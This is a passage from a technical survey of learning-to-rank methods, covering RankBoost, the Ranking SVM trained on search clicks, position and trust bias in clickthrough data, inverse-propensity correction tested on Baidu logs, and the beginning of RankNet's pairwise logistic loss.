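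With 100 or 200 other viewers as features, vector similarity performed almost as well as RankBoost. For target viewers who had rated no more than 40 films, it beat RankBoost on three of the four measures and nearly tied on the fourth. Half of those ratings were held out for testing, so RankBoost had at most 20 films from which to learn a separate function for each person, while vector similarity has no such function to fit. Vector similarity got worse as the amount of data grew, and for people with more than 100 ratings it only roughly matched the nearest neighbor method on most measures. RankBoost kept improving with more features and more ratings. Vector similarity might therefore be the better choice at first for a service with many new users. Freund and colleagues suggested including it among RankBoost's weak rankings, so that the combination could rely on it when data were scarce.

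Other researchers soon used RankBoost to rank different kinds of candidates, including sentences produced by a language-generation system. Freund and colleagues report that its performance in document retrieval depended greatly on the quality of the feedback.

### When AdaBoost does the same job

Freund and colleagues left open whether RankBoost ranks good items above bad ones any better than AdaBoost, which is designed only to classify them. The usual measure of such a ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the share of good-bad pairs that the scores put in the right order. Other researchers had found in experiments that AdaBoost does very well on AUC. Rudin and Schapire (2009) gave an explanation in *Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost*.

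Let F₊ be the sum of e^(−H(x)) over the good items and F₋ the sum of e^(H(x)) over the bad ones. AdaBoost minimizes F₊ + F₋. RankBoost minimizes the sum of e^(−(H(x₁) − H(x₀))) over all pairs of a good item x₁ and a bad item x₀, which equals F₊ × F₋. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies F₊ by e^(−c) and F₋ by e^c, so it changes the sum but not the product. For example, if F₊ is 8 and F₋ is 2, the sum is 10 and the product is 16. Adding ½ ln 4 = 0.69 to every score makes both terms 4, which lowers the sum to 8 and leaves the product at 16. The constant that minimizes the sum always makes the two terms equal. The sum is then twice the square root of the product, so minimizing the sum also minimizes the product.

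AdaBoost can learn this constant if its weak classifiers include one that always predicts "good". Rudin and Schapire proved that AdaBoost then also minimizes RankBoost's loss, and that the two methods reach the same AUC, provided that no good item has the same score as a bad one. Conversely, adding the right constant to RankBoost's scores gives a classifier with the same error rate as AdaBoost's, as long as no item lies exactly on the decision boundary.

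The equivalence between RankBoost and AdaBoost holds only for the training data and in the limit of many rounds, so it doesn't guarantee equal results on new items. Rudin and Schapire found that with fewer rounds, RankBoost tends to reach a good ranking sooner, while AdaBoost tends to reach a good classification sooner. They recommend choosing between them by whichever matters more.

The result also applies only to a single collection of good and bad items. In web search, items are compared only within a query, so RankBoost's loss is a sum of products F₊ × F₋, one for each query, and no single constant can balance F₊ and F₋ for every query. The result doesn't cover graded labels or arbitrary preferences between pairs either.

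Rudin and Schapire also examined the margin, the smallest score difference among the training pairs when the weights α sum to 1. Their bound on the error for new data suggests that a larger margin is better, but RankBoost doesn't always find the largest one. In one small example, it converges to a margin of 1/3 when 3/8 is possible. They designed a variant that reaches the maximum under certain conditions, but they didn't test whether it ranks new items better.

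The equivalence doesn't seem to extend to support vector machines, except when both versions rank every training pair correctly. Rudin and Schapire trace this to the hinge loss, which is zero for items beyond the margin. A support vector machine trained to classify items can therefore rank them differently from one trained on pairs.

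## Ranking SVM: learning from search clicks, 2002

The pairwise methods of the late 1990s needed preference data, but few search engine users take the time to rate results. Joachims proposed deriving preferences from clickthrough data, which are logs of each query, the results shown and the results clicked. These logs cost almost nothing to collect. In his system, each link on the results page led to a server that recorded the click and forwarded the user to the chosen page.

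### Why a click is not a grade

The simplest way to use a click is to count the page as relevant. Boyan, Freitag and Joachims (1996), in *A Machine Learning Architecture for Optimizing Web Search Engines*, had done this with LASER, a search engine for about 30,000 pages from Carnegie Mellon University's computer science department. Over four weeks, LASER answered 1,400 queries, ranking the results for each with one of three scoring functions chosen at random. The first counted how many query words a page contained. The second, TFIDF, gave more weight to words that were frequent on the page and rare elsewhere. The third added hand-tuned settings, such as extra weight for words in titles. Users clicked at least one result for about half of the queries.

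Each row of the table corresponds to the function that produced the list the user saw. Each column gives the average rank of the clicked pages under one of the three functions.

| List shown by | Rank under word count | Rank under TFIDF | Rank under hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 6.26 | 46.94 | 28.87 |
| TFIDF | 54.02 | 6.18 | 13.76 |
| Hand-tuned | 48.52 | 24.61 | 6.04 |

On the lists that users saw, the average click was at rank 6.26, 6.18 or 6.04. These differences are well within the margins of error of about one rank, although people who looked at the rankings judged them to be of very different quality. Joachims's explanation was that users scan roughly the first ten results and click on the most promising of those, whether the ten are good or bad. A page at rank 10,000 gets no clicks even if it is the best one for the query. A click therefore indicates a result's relevance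 relative to the others the user saw, rather than on a fixed scale.

Joachims's evidence is a little weaker than it sounds. By May 1996, LASER had answered more queries and had a fourth function, with settings an algorithm had learned from the clicks. The average click ranks were 6.33 for the word count, 6.05 for TFIDF, 5.33 for the hand-tuned function and 4.87 for the learned one. Boyan and colleagues took the last figure as a sign that learning had helped, with 88% confidence. Average click rank therefore does vary with quality, but the difference between a crude word count and the best available function is small, at about 1.5 ranks.

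### The extraction rule

Joachims gives the example of someone who searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. If this person read the list from the top, they saw result 2 and skipped it before clicking on result 3, so result 3 is probably more relevant than result 2. By the same reasoning, result 7 is probably more relevant than results 2, 4, 5 and 6. The rule is to prefer each clicked result to every unclicked result above it, which here gives five preferences but no grades for individual results.

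The click on result 1 yields no preference, because no result is ranked above it. The rule also leaves out results 8 to 10, which the user may never have seen, and it doesn't order the three clicked results among themselves. The preferences are more likely than not to be correct, but only if the titles and summaries give a fair idea of the pages. A later eye-tracking study supported the assumption that people usually read results from top to bottom.

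Every preference from this rule favors a result over one shown above it. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* points out that reversing the whole list would therefore satisfy all of them. A training method that relies on these preferences needs something else to keep good results at the top.

If every unclicked result counts as irrelevant, including those below the last click, the three clicked results in the example would each be preferred to all seven unclicked ones. That gives 21 preferences, 16 of which agree with the order shown. *Context Models For Web Search Personalization* (2015) compared several ways of extracting pairs from clicks to train RankNet, and this simple one worked best. However, many of the added preferences may only reflect position bias, the tendency to click on higher results whatever their relevance.

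### From Kendall's tau to a classifier

Joachims started from the assumption that each query q has an ideal ranking r*. If r_f(q) is the ranking that a scoring function f produces, the best f has the highest expected Kendall's tau,

τ_P(f) = ∫ τ(r_f(q), r*) dPr(q, r*),

where Pr is the probability distribution of queries and their ideal rankings. Nobody knows this distribution, so he maximized the average tau over n training queries instead. That means finding the function with the fewest misordered pairs in total.

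Reducing Q, the number of misordered pairs for a query, also guarantees a minimum level of average precision, a standard measure for search results. To calculate it, one goes down the list, notes at each relevant document what share of the documents so far are relevant, and averages these shares. With R relevant documents, the average precision is at least

(√1 + √2 + … + √R)² / (R · (Q + R(R + 1)/2)).

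For two relevant documents and three misordered pairs, the lower bound on average precision is 0.49. The relevant documents must be at ranks 1 and 5, where the actual average precision is 0.7, or at ranks 2 and 4, where it is 0.5.

A linear function places document d_i above d_j if w·Φ(q, d_i) > w·Φ(q, d_j), where Φ(q, d) lists the features of the match between query and document. Each preference is one such inequality, and the task is to find weights w that satisfy as many as possible. Since this problem is NP-hard, Joachims relaxed it with a slack variable ξ for each pair:

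minimize ½ w·w + C Σ ξ_{i,j,k}

subject to w·Φ(q_k, d_i) ≥ w·Φ(q_k, d_j) + 1 − ξ_{i,j,k} and ξ_{i,j,k} ≥ 0,

for every query q_k and every pair in which d_i should rank above d_j. At the solution, the sum of the slacks is the total hinge loss, which is at least the number of misordered pairs. Apart from the grouping by query, this is the support vector machine on difference vectors that Herbrich and colleagues had used for ordinal regression. The problem is convex, so it has no false minima in which the training could get stuck.

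The Ranking SVM compares only pages returned for the same query, while ordinal regression also compares pages across queries. Suppose the relevant page for one query scores 5 and the irrelevant one 4, while for another query the scores are 2 and 1. Both lists are in the right order, but ordinal regression would still count an error because the second query's relevant page (2) scores below the first query's irrelevant one (4).

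For clickthrough data, Joachims replaced the full ranking r* with the preferences extracted from the clicks. This gives more weight to queries that produce more preferences, because they add more slacks to the sum. A query with a single click on result 10 produces nine preferences, so it counts nine times as much as a query with a single click on result 2, which produces one.

### The Striver experiments

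To test the method, Joachims built Striver, a meta-search engine, which combines the results of other engines. Striver sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, AltaVista and Hotbot, pooled their top links, ranked the pool and showed the first 50 links by title and address only. For ranking, it used 38 features based on a page's ranks in the five engines and three based on the match between the query and the page's title or address. About 20,000 other features mostly recorded a page's domain, country code or exact address.

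In October 2001, Joachims used Striver for all his own searches, with results merged from Google and MSNSearch. He clicked on at least one result for 112 queries. When he trained on some of these queries and tested on the rest, the share of violated preferences fell to around 10% as the number of training queries grew to 80. Google's and MSNSearch's own rankings violated far more, but the comparison is biased against them by design, because the extraction rule only produces preferences that contradict the displayed list, which was built from their rankings.

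For each clicked page, Joachims also added 50 preferences that ranked it above random pages from the pool. No user had expressed these preferences, but he expected most of them to hold in an ideal ranking. They stabilized the training and kept the learned ranking somewhat close to the original ones. Without them, the weights could have drifted toward a reversed list. In the example with clicks on 1, 3 and 7, the extraction rule yields 5 preferences from skipped results, while the random pages add 150, or 97% of the total. He reports no run with only one kind of preference, so the experiments don't show how much the extraction rule contributed. He also doesn't say whether the 10% error includes the random pairs, which should be easier to order correctly.

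In the second experiment, about 20 researchers and students in the artificial intelligence unit at the University of Dortmund began using Striver on October 31, 2001. By November 20 they had entered 260 queries that led to at least one click. Joachims trained the Ranking SVM on these queries and tested the result until December 2. For each query, Striver merged the learned ranking with one from Google, MSNSearch or Toprank, so that a user reading down the list saw almost equally many results from the top of each ranking. Toprank was a simple baseline that listed the pages any engine had ranked first, then those any engine had ranked second, and so on.

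| Learned ranking against | More clicks on learned | More clicks on other | Equal clicks | No clicks | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 27 | 19 | 88 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 40 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 52 |

All three differences are statistically significant at the 95% level, but the test treats each query as independent. With only about 20 people, a few frequent searchers could have supplied much of the evidence.

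The learned weights reflect this group's interests. Pages from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers, had a weight of 0.22, German pages 0.17, and Finnish pages −0.15. Joachims considered these weights reasonable because many of the queries were for scientific material. He argued from this result for fitting search engines to small, similar groups, whereas the big engines had to serve everyone with one function. The result is good evidence for that claim, but it does little to show whether his function would have beaten Google for the general public. He left open how large such a group should be, since more users supply more data but have less in common.

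The largest weight, 0.60, went to the match between the query and the page's title. Striver's users saw little except the title before they clicked, so this weight may partly reflect how promising a page looked rather than how useful it was. The online test can't separate the two because it also counts clicks. Joachims cites his earlier work, in which this kind of test agreed with manual relevance judgments, but that result relies on the assumptions that users click more often on more relevant links and that nothing else affects their choice.

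### Query chains

Clicks on a single list of results give a search engine no information about pages it failed to return. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) gives the example of someone who searched Cornell University's library website for "NDLF", looking for the National Digital Library Foundation, and got only staff meeting notes that mentioned it. People often reword a query after results like these. If they then click on a page, they would probably have preferred to see that page for their first query too.

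Radlinski and Joachims call such a sequence of queries a query chain. To find chains, they grouped queries that came from the same internet address within half an hour of each other. This rule was right for 91.6% of the query pairs in a hand-labeled sample. A trained classifier reached an accuracy of 94.3%, but they judged the gain too small to justify the extra computation.

Within each list, they used the 2002 rule and added a second one, which prefers result 1 to result 2 if the user clicked only on the first. They also applied the resulting preferences to the previous query in the chain. Two further rules compare a clicked page with the results of an earlier query:

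- If the user clicked on something in the earlier list, the new page beats every unclicked result there, down to one place below the last click.
- If the user clicked on nothing in the earlier list, the new page beats its top two results.

If someone searches for "special collections", clicks on nothing, then searches for "rare books" and clicks on a page, that page should rank above the original top two results for the query "special collections".

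Radlinski and Joachims compared these preferences with the rankings of five judges, who ranked the pages that 16 people had found while searching. The judges agreed with 84.5% of the preferences from the rule for lists without clicks, almost as often as they agreed with each other (86.4%). They agreed with only 68.0% of the preferences for lists with clicks. When a search ends without a click and leads to a successful one, that is strong evidence that the first results were poor.

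To use these preferences, the scoring function had to be able to bring in new pages. Radlinski and Joachims therefore gave it a feature for every word-document pair, which equals 1 if the query contains that word and the page is that document. A positive weight raises the document for any query with the word, even if the document doesn't contain it. Another 28 features describe the document's original rank, each equal to 1 if the document was at or above a certain position, such as 5 or 100.

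They guarded against reversal by requiring a weight of at least 1 for each rank feature. The original top result then starts at least 28 points ahead of a page missing from the original results. To overtake it, the missing page needs a large word-document weight. The SVM keeps w short, so it assigns such a weight only if enough preferences support it. The minimum weight replaces the random pairs used in 2002 and sets a fixed limit on how easily clicks can change the order.

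Between June and December 2004, the library's search engine recorded 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks, which yielded 120,134 preferences. Of these, 45,610 came from the rules for single lists. Radlinski and Joachims trained one function on all the preferences and another on just those 45,610, then tested them by showing the site's users merged lists of results, as in Striver.

| Comparison | More clicks on function trained with chains | More clicks on other | No difference |
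|---|---|---|---|
| Against the original ranking | 392 | 239 | 579 |
| Against training without chains | 211 | 160 | 855 |

Among the queries where users favored one list, the function trained with chains won 62% against the original ranking and 57% against the function trained without chains. Both differences are significant at the 99% level. The comparison with the function trained without chains is the fairer measure of what chains add, and the gain there is modest.

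The learned weights show where the improvement came from. The largest, 22.8, linked the word "lexus", for which the original engine had found nothing, to the page for Lexis-Nexis, a database whose name people often misspelled. The four lowest weights all moved meeting notes down in the results for "ndlf". The engine had never indexed the foundation's own site, so it could learn only which pages were unhelpful. This kind of learning doesn't help with words nobody has searched for before, but it suits a site with 13,500 pages and repetitive queries, where at least one of the 100 most common words (leaving out words like "of") appeared in 38% of searches.

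Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, tested the method with simulated users, which let them control how badly users misjudged the summaries. At the four noise levels they used, 5%, 11%, 18% and 48% of the preferences between documents of different relevance were reversed. The rankings improved at every level, though less at higher ones, and most of the gain came in the first two rounds of collecting clicks and retraining. However, the simulated users read each list from the top, as the extraction rules assume, so the simulation did not test how well the method works when users read in a different order.

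### Faster training

Radlinski and Joachims wrote that their 120,134 preferences were close to the limit of what SVM software could handle in reasonable time. Joachims's SVM-Light, the standard program, treated each pair as a separate training example. When the pairs came from one large collection, it became impractical above about 4,000 documents.

Joachims's *Training Linear SVMs in Linear Time* (2006) removed the need to list the pairs. It replaced the pairs' separate slacks with a single ξ, equal to their average. The problem then has 2^m constraints, one for each subset of the m pairs, but the algorithm needs very few of them. It starts with none, finds the best w, adds the constraint that this w violates most, and repeats until w violates no constraint by more than a chosen tolerance. The number of rounds has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of documents.

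The most violated constraint is the one for the subset containing every pair in which the preferred document's score minus the other's is below 1. The sum of these pairs' difference vectors adds each document's vector once for every pair in which it is preferred and subtracts it once for every pair in which it isn't, so the algorithm needs only these counts. For example, if two relevant documents score 2.0 and 0.5 and three irrelevant ones score 1.2, 0.1 and −1.0, the relevant documents are in one and two of these pairs, and the irrelevant ones are in two, one and none. After sorting the documents by score, the algorithm can find all the counts in one pass for each relevance level. With a fixed number of levels, the time for n documents therefore grows in proportion to n log n instead of n².

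Training took about five minutes on 804,414 news stories in two classes of nearly equal size, which form roughly 160 billion pairs. However, training time rises with the number of levels, and *Training linear ranking SVMs in linearithmic time using red-black trees* (2010) describes the speedup as limited to special settings.

Slow training had also distorted comparisons between methods. Chapelle and Keerthi (2009), in *Efficient algorithms for ranking with SVMs*, found that the published Ranking SVM results on LETOR, a public benchmark for learning to rank, came from SVM-Light runs that stopped after 5,000 steps. They repeated the test on LETOR's version of the OHSUMED medical collection, using the benchmark's settings for C. The shortened training gave an NDCG of 0.414 over the top ten results. Full training with SVM-Light gave 0.442 but took more than 15 hours, while their algorithm, which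 uses the squared hinge loss, reached 0.452 in 3.4 seconds. A better choice of C raised the score to 0.454, the best published result on this collection, where the Ranking SVM had appeared to be among the worst methods. However, with only 106 queries, most of the differences between methods are too small to be statistically significant.

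## Testing what clicks say about preference, from 2005

The Ranking SVM learned from pairs chosen by the rule that a clicked result is better than the unclicked results above it. The rule assumes that the user looked at those results and found them less promising, which a click log can't confirm. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tested the rule by recording people's eye movements while they used Google and asking other people to judge the same results.

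### The eye-tracking study

Thirty-four Cornell undergraduates answered the same ten questions, each starting from a Google query of their own choice. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of the statistician Michael Jordan, and five asked for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The eye tracker produced usable data for 29 students. A second phase tested 22 new students and produced usable data for 16. Six of the 16 saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw all the results on the page, usually ten, in reverse order. None of these students suspected that the results had been changed.

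Five judges ordered the abstracts (a result's title, snippet and address) by how promising they looked. For the second phase, they also ordered the pages themselves. When two judges each preferred one of a pair of abstracts, they chose the same one in 89.5% of cases in the first phase and 82.5% in the second. These rates are a rough upper limit on how often clicks can be expected to match a judge's preferences.

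On average, students read from top to bottom. Before clicking on result 3, they had looked at result 2 83% of the time and at result 1 74% of the time. These figures are probably slightly low, because the tracker sometimes failed to record a look even at the result the student clicked. Students looked at the result just below a click about half the time. Attention dropped sharply after the fifth or sixth result, where the visible part of the page usually ended.

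### Trust in the order and the quality of the other results

Students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. The first result might have been better, so Joachims and colleagues compared the clicks with the judges' preferences. The table shows the number of second-phase result pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two.

| Order shown | Abstract the judges preferred | Clicked only result 1 | Clicked only result 2 |
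|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Result 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Result 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | Result 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Result 2 | 10 | 7 |

In the normal order, the better abstract got the click 19 of 20 times at rank 1 but only 2 of 7 times at rank 2. If position had no influence, the two rates would be about the same. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because students seemed to rely on Google to put the best result first. The counts are small, and trust may not be the whole explanation. In the first phase, the tracker recorded a look at result 2 before only 57% of the clicks on result 1, so some students may have clicked before they compared the two.

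Quality bias means that clicks depend on the quality of the other results on the page. Students who saw the reversed list clicked less often (0.64 clicks per query against 0.80) and further down (average rank 4.03 against 2.66). Even among clicks in the top five positions, the abstracts they chose were worse, with an average place of 3.27 in the judges' order, compared with 2.67 for the normal and swapped lists. A click on a poor list therefore indicates a less relevant result than a click on a good list. People may lower their standards when the alternatives are poor, but someone with fixed standards who occasionally clicks on a weak abstract will also do so more often when the top five contain more weak abstracts.

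### How often the extraction rules were right

Because both biases make a click unreliable as a grade, Joachims and colleagues tested five rules that turn clicks into preferences. The table gives the percentage of extracted preferences that matched a judge's. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Rule | Abstracts, first phase | Abstracts, second phase | Pages, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked result over all unclicked results above it | 80.8 | 83.1 | 78.2 |
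| The same, using only the last click | 83.1 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Clicked result over the unclicked result just above it | 82.3 | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| Clicked result over the unclicked result just below it | 84.1 | 70.4 | 67.4 |
| Later click over earlier click | 67.2 | 46.9 | 64.3 |
| Agreement between judges | 89.5 | 82.5 | 86.4 |

The 2002 rule, in the first row, performed well. Its accuracy was 88.0% on the normal lists of the second phase, 79.6% on the swapped ones and 83.0% on the reversed ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. It was somewhat less accurate for pages than for abstracts, as expected, because students chose from the abstracts.

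The rule that favors a clicked result over the one just below it has the highest score in the first phase, but the score is misleading because the rule always agrees with Google's order and is therefore right whenever Google is. Joachims and colleagues calculated that it would be 62.4% accurate even if everyone blindly clicked on the first result. It still scored 70.0% on the reversed lists, where the displayed order works against it, so clicks add some information. *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* (2007), the extended journal version, also covers query chains.

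### Why accurate preferences can still mislead

Preferences extracted from clicks can each be correct and still misrepresent what most users prefer. Suppose 100 people read result A and then result B below it. Eighty prefer A and click on it, while 20 prefer B, skip A and click on B. The 2002 rule extracts 20 preferences for B over A and none for A over B, because a click on the top result yields no preference. All 20 are correct for the people who clicked on B, but a learner trained only on them ranks B first, although 80 of the 100 people prefer A. If the engine then shows B first, the next log yields 80 preferences for A over B and none for B over A, and retraining reverses the order again.

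Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, wanted a remedy that needs no added heuristic, such as the random pairs in the Striver experiments. Randomly swapping neighboring results would produce balanced preferences, but users would see worse rankings while the engine collected the data. Joachims and his colleagues instead modeled how likely people are to look at each position and corrected for it afterward.

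### Two models of clicking

The position-based model assumes that people click on a result if they examine its position and find the result relevant:

P(click on document d at rank k) = e_k · r_d,

where e_k is the chance that a user examines rank k and r_d is the chance that the user finds d relevant to the query. The other results on the page make no difference.

The cascade model assumes that people read from the top, click on the first relevant result and leave. If r_k is the chance that the result at rank k is relevant, then

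P(click at rank k) = r_k · (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) … (1 − r_{k−1}).

If a result at rank 2 has a relevance of 0.5 and people examine that rank with probability 0.8, the position-based model gives it a click probability of 0.4, whatever is above it. In the cascade model, its click probability is 0.45 if the result above it has a relevance of 0.1, but only 0.05 if that result has a relevance of 0.9.

Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the order of results on a major search engine and measured the effect on clicks. Simple models in which attention fades with rank fitted poorly. The cascade model explained the clicks best, though only for the top few ranks. In its basic form it allows one click per query, so it can't describe someone who clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. Both kinds of model leave out trust bias, because they assume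 that a result's position doesn't affect how relevant it seems once the user examines it.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of examination

Joachims and colleagues used the position-based model to correct the training data. They divided each click by the chance that the user examined the clicked result's position. Statisticians call this chance a propensity and the method inverse-propensity weighting.

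Suppose people always examine rank 1 but examine rank 5 with probability 0.25. In 100 searches, result A at rank 1 is relevant to 30 people, and result B at rank 5 is relevant to 60. If people click on every relevant result they examine, A gets 30 clicks and B gets about 15, so A looks twice as good. Weighting each click by 1/p, where p is the probability that people examine that rank, makes each click on A count as 1 and each click on B count as 4. The totals become 30 and about 60, which match the number of people each result is relevant to. The correction works on average for any relevant result because people see it with probability p and each click on it counts as 1/p.

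The drawback is variance. If each search is an independent draw with a 60% chance that B is relevant, the number of clicks on B has a standard deviation of 3.6, and the weight of 4 increases this to 14.3. If everyone examined B, the standard deviation would be only 4.9. Matching that precision at rank 5 takes about 8.5 times as many searches. Joachims and colleagues limited the variance by clipping, which replaces propensities below a threshold with the threshold itself but brings back some of the bias. With a threshold of 0.5, the weight for B falls to 2 and the standard deviation to 7.1, but B's expected total falls to 30, the same as A's.

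In the Ranking SVM, the weights multiply the hinge losses. Each click j becomes a training example with a query q_j, a clicked document d_j and a propensity p_j. The method, Propensity SVM-Rank, solves

minimize ½ w·w + (C/n) Σ_j (1/p_j) Σ_d ξ_{j,d},

where n is the number of clicks, d runs over all other candidates for the query (often a few hundred), and ξ_{j,d} is the slack for ranking d_j above d, as in the 2002 method.

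The clicked document should score higher than the candidates shown below it as well as those above it, so the preferences no longer all oppose the displayed order. The number of candidates that score above a clicked document is its rank minus 1, so training moves relevant documents up the list without treating the unclicked ones as irrelevant.

To estimate the propensities, a search engine can swap the top result with the result at another rank for a small share of searches. If a document gets clicks in 40% of searches at rank 1 and 10% at rank 5, the propensity at rank 5 is a quarter of that at rank 1. Only ratios matter, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which ranking function is best.

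The method still works if people sometimes click on irrelevant results, provided they do so equally often at every rank. Trust bias violates this condition. Joachims and colleagues wrote that they could extend the model to cover it but left out the details.

They first tested Propensity SVM-Rank on simulated clicks. They ranked documents from a public dataset of graded search results with a weak function, then generated clicks by assuming that a user examines each result with probability 1/rank. About a third of the clicks fell on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, Propensity SVM-Rank approached the accuracy of a Ranking SVM trained on all the true grades. The version without weights hardly improved with more data, though it did better than the weighted version when clicks were few. Overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could make the results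 worse.

They also ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles. They trained on 21 days of clicks and then showed users merged lists, as in the Striver experiments. Propensity SVM-Rank won 87 queries, lost 48 and tied 83 against the engine's hand-tuned function. Against the unweighted Ranking SVM, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. Both differences are statistically significant.

### Results on Baidu's search logs

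The simulated clicks followed the same position-based model that the correction assumes. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) showed that the correction did significantly worse when the simulated users instead followed a cascade-type model.

Large-scale tests on real clicks became possible when the Chinese search engine Baidu released more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, with expert grades for about 397,000 query-document pairs. The dataset's creators found that four correction methods did no better overall than training without correction. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, distrusted this result because a random ordering scored higher than any of those models. They removed placeholder documents, which made up about a fifth of the data, estimated the position bias from the logs, tuned every method and repeated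 the comparison.

The table shows DCG over the top ten results, which is NDCG before dividing by the best possible total. The small networks reordered results using a language model's text representations, while the other models learned directly from the text. LambdaRank is a pairwise loss that gives more weight to pairs whose order affects NDCG most. Its corrected version learns separate weights for clicked and unclicked results, and the other corrected versions use inverse-propensity weighting.

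| Model and training loss | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, single documents | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Small network, whole lists | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Small network, LambdaRank | 8.23 | 8.22 |
| Language model, single documents | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Language model, whole lists | 8.48 | 7.45 |

The gains on simulated clicks did not carry over to real ones. Correction made almost no difference to the small networks and made the language models clearly worse. The choice of loss mattered a good deal. BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s that uses no clicks, scored 9.54 and beat every model trained on clicks. The comparison didn't include Propensity SVM-Rank itself, but it used the same weighting.

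Four ways of estimating position bias from the logs all showed that it was strong, and correcting for it made the models better at predicting clicks, so a lack of bias doesn't explain the failure. Hager and colleagues offer several other explanations. The models learned from the top ten results, while the graded test documents also included results sampled from the top thousand. Only 12.7% of the test queries appeared in the training data. Experts may also judge relevance differently from people who are searching for something themselves. The live test on scientific articles counted users' clicks, so its success doesn't contradict the failure on Baidu's expert grades.

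Another possible problem is that an engine almost always shows a document at the same rank. If a document always appears at rank 3 and gets clicks in 10% of searches, an examination chance of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.2 fit the log as well as an examination chance of 0.2 and a relevance of 0.5. Hager and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Unidentified and Confounded?* for models that learn relevance and position effects together, and showed that the engine's own ranking can also distort these models in other ways when their assumptions don't hold. In the 2024 study, a lack of varied positions seemed an unlikely cause for Baidu because the four estimates of the bias agreed.

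Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, found that plain inverse-propensity weighting did slightly worse than uncorrected training on a subset of 485,342 Baidu sessions, with an NDCG over the top ten of 0.4925 against 0.4948. They blamed the assumption that people click on every relevant result they examine. In Baidu's data, only about 1.2% of the sessions with clicks had more than two, probably because people stop once they have found what they need, so a good result may go unclicked even though the user saw it. A method that treated unclicked results in well-examined positions as more likely to be irrelevant did far worse, at 0.4085. Yu and colleagues added a second weight for the chance that a list receives a click at all, which raised the score to 0.5020, a small but statistically significant gain over uncorrected training.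 Uncorrected training and the two-weight method both beat BM25 (0.4769), perhaps because one of their 14 input features was a relevance score from a pretrained language model.

*RewardRank* (2025) trained on whether a list received any click and reported a DCG of 8.42 on Baidu's data, slightly better than the 8.23 for uncorrected LambdaRank but well below BM25's 9.54 in the 2024 test. According to *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026), practitioners still have no good measure of how much bias remains after a correction. So when a ranking fails to improve, it is hard to tell whether the correction failed or something else limits the result.

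## RankNet: the logistic loss on pairs, 2005

While Joachims and his colleagues were studying what could be learned from clicks, a group at Microsoft was training a ranking function on grades from human judges. Microsoft's search engine, then called MSN Search, used a ranking system named The Flying Dutchman, which took several days and a cluster of computers to train and could learn only linear functions. In 2004, Microsoft Research and the search team set out to improve on it. Their first result was RankNet, a neural network trained on pairs of pages. Burges tells this history in *RankNet*, a Microsoft Research retrospective written about ten years later.

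Burges and colleagues wanted a function that scores one page at a time, because comparing pages in pairs is too slow for many uses. They also wanted to avoid the thresholds between ranks that Herbrich and colleagues and PRank had to fit. They considered ordinal regression "an unnecessarily hard problem" for search, because a reader of search results concludes only that the engine rates each page at least as highly as the next. They also wanted a differentiable cost, so that gradient descent could train any model whose score changes smoothly with its weights. They chose neural networks because even a small one can represent a wide range of functions and often scores new pages faster than a kernel method.

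### From target probabilities to a loss

Each training example is a pair of pages, i and j, with a target probability P̄ that i should rank above j. If all the judges prefer i, the target is 1, and if eight out of ten prefer it, the target can be 0.8. RankNet gives the pages scores s_i and s_j and converts the score difference o = s_i − s_j into a predicted probability with the logistic function:

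P = e^o/(1 + e^o).

The cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits its target, is

C = −P̄ log P − (1 − P̄) log(1 − P).

Since log P = o − log(1 + e^o) and log(1 − P) = −log(1 + e^o), this simplifies to

C = −P̄·o + log(1 + e^o).

With a target of 1, C equals log(1 + e^(−o)), the logistic loss. With a target of 0, C is the same loss with the two pages swapped. A target in between gives a weighted average of these two losses, so a target of 0.8 has the same effect as eight judgments for i and two for j.

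The slope of C with respect to o is P − P̄, the predicted probability minus the target. Gradient descent therefore moves s_i by an amount proportional to P̄ − P and s_j equally far in the opposite direction. Training increases o where the slope in the table is negative and decreases it where the slope is positive.

| Score difference o | Predicted P | Slope, target 1 | Slope, target 0.8 | Slope, target 0.5 |
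|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.88 | −0.68 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

With a target of 1, training always pushes the two pages' scores further apart, though the push weakens as the difference grows. If the target is 0.8, the push stops when the scores differ by 1.39, because the prediction then equals the target.

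A target of 0.5 represents a tie and pulls the two scores together. Statisticians already did the same by counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, as Butler and Whelan (2000) describe in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. This violates the model's assumption that a comparison has only two outcomes, but they note that it can work well when the goal is only to estimate strengths, which is all a ranking needs. Predicting how often ties occur requires an extended model with a third outcome, such as the one Roger Davidson proposed in 1970.

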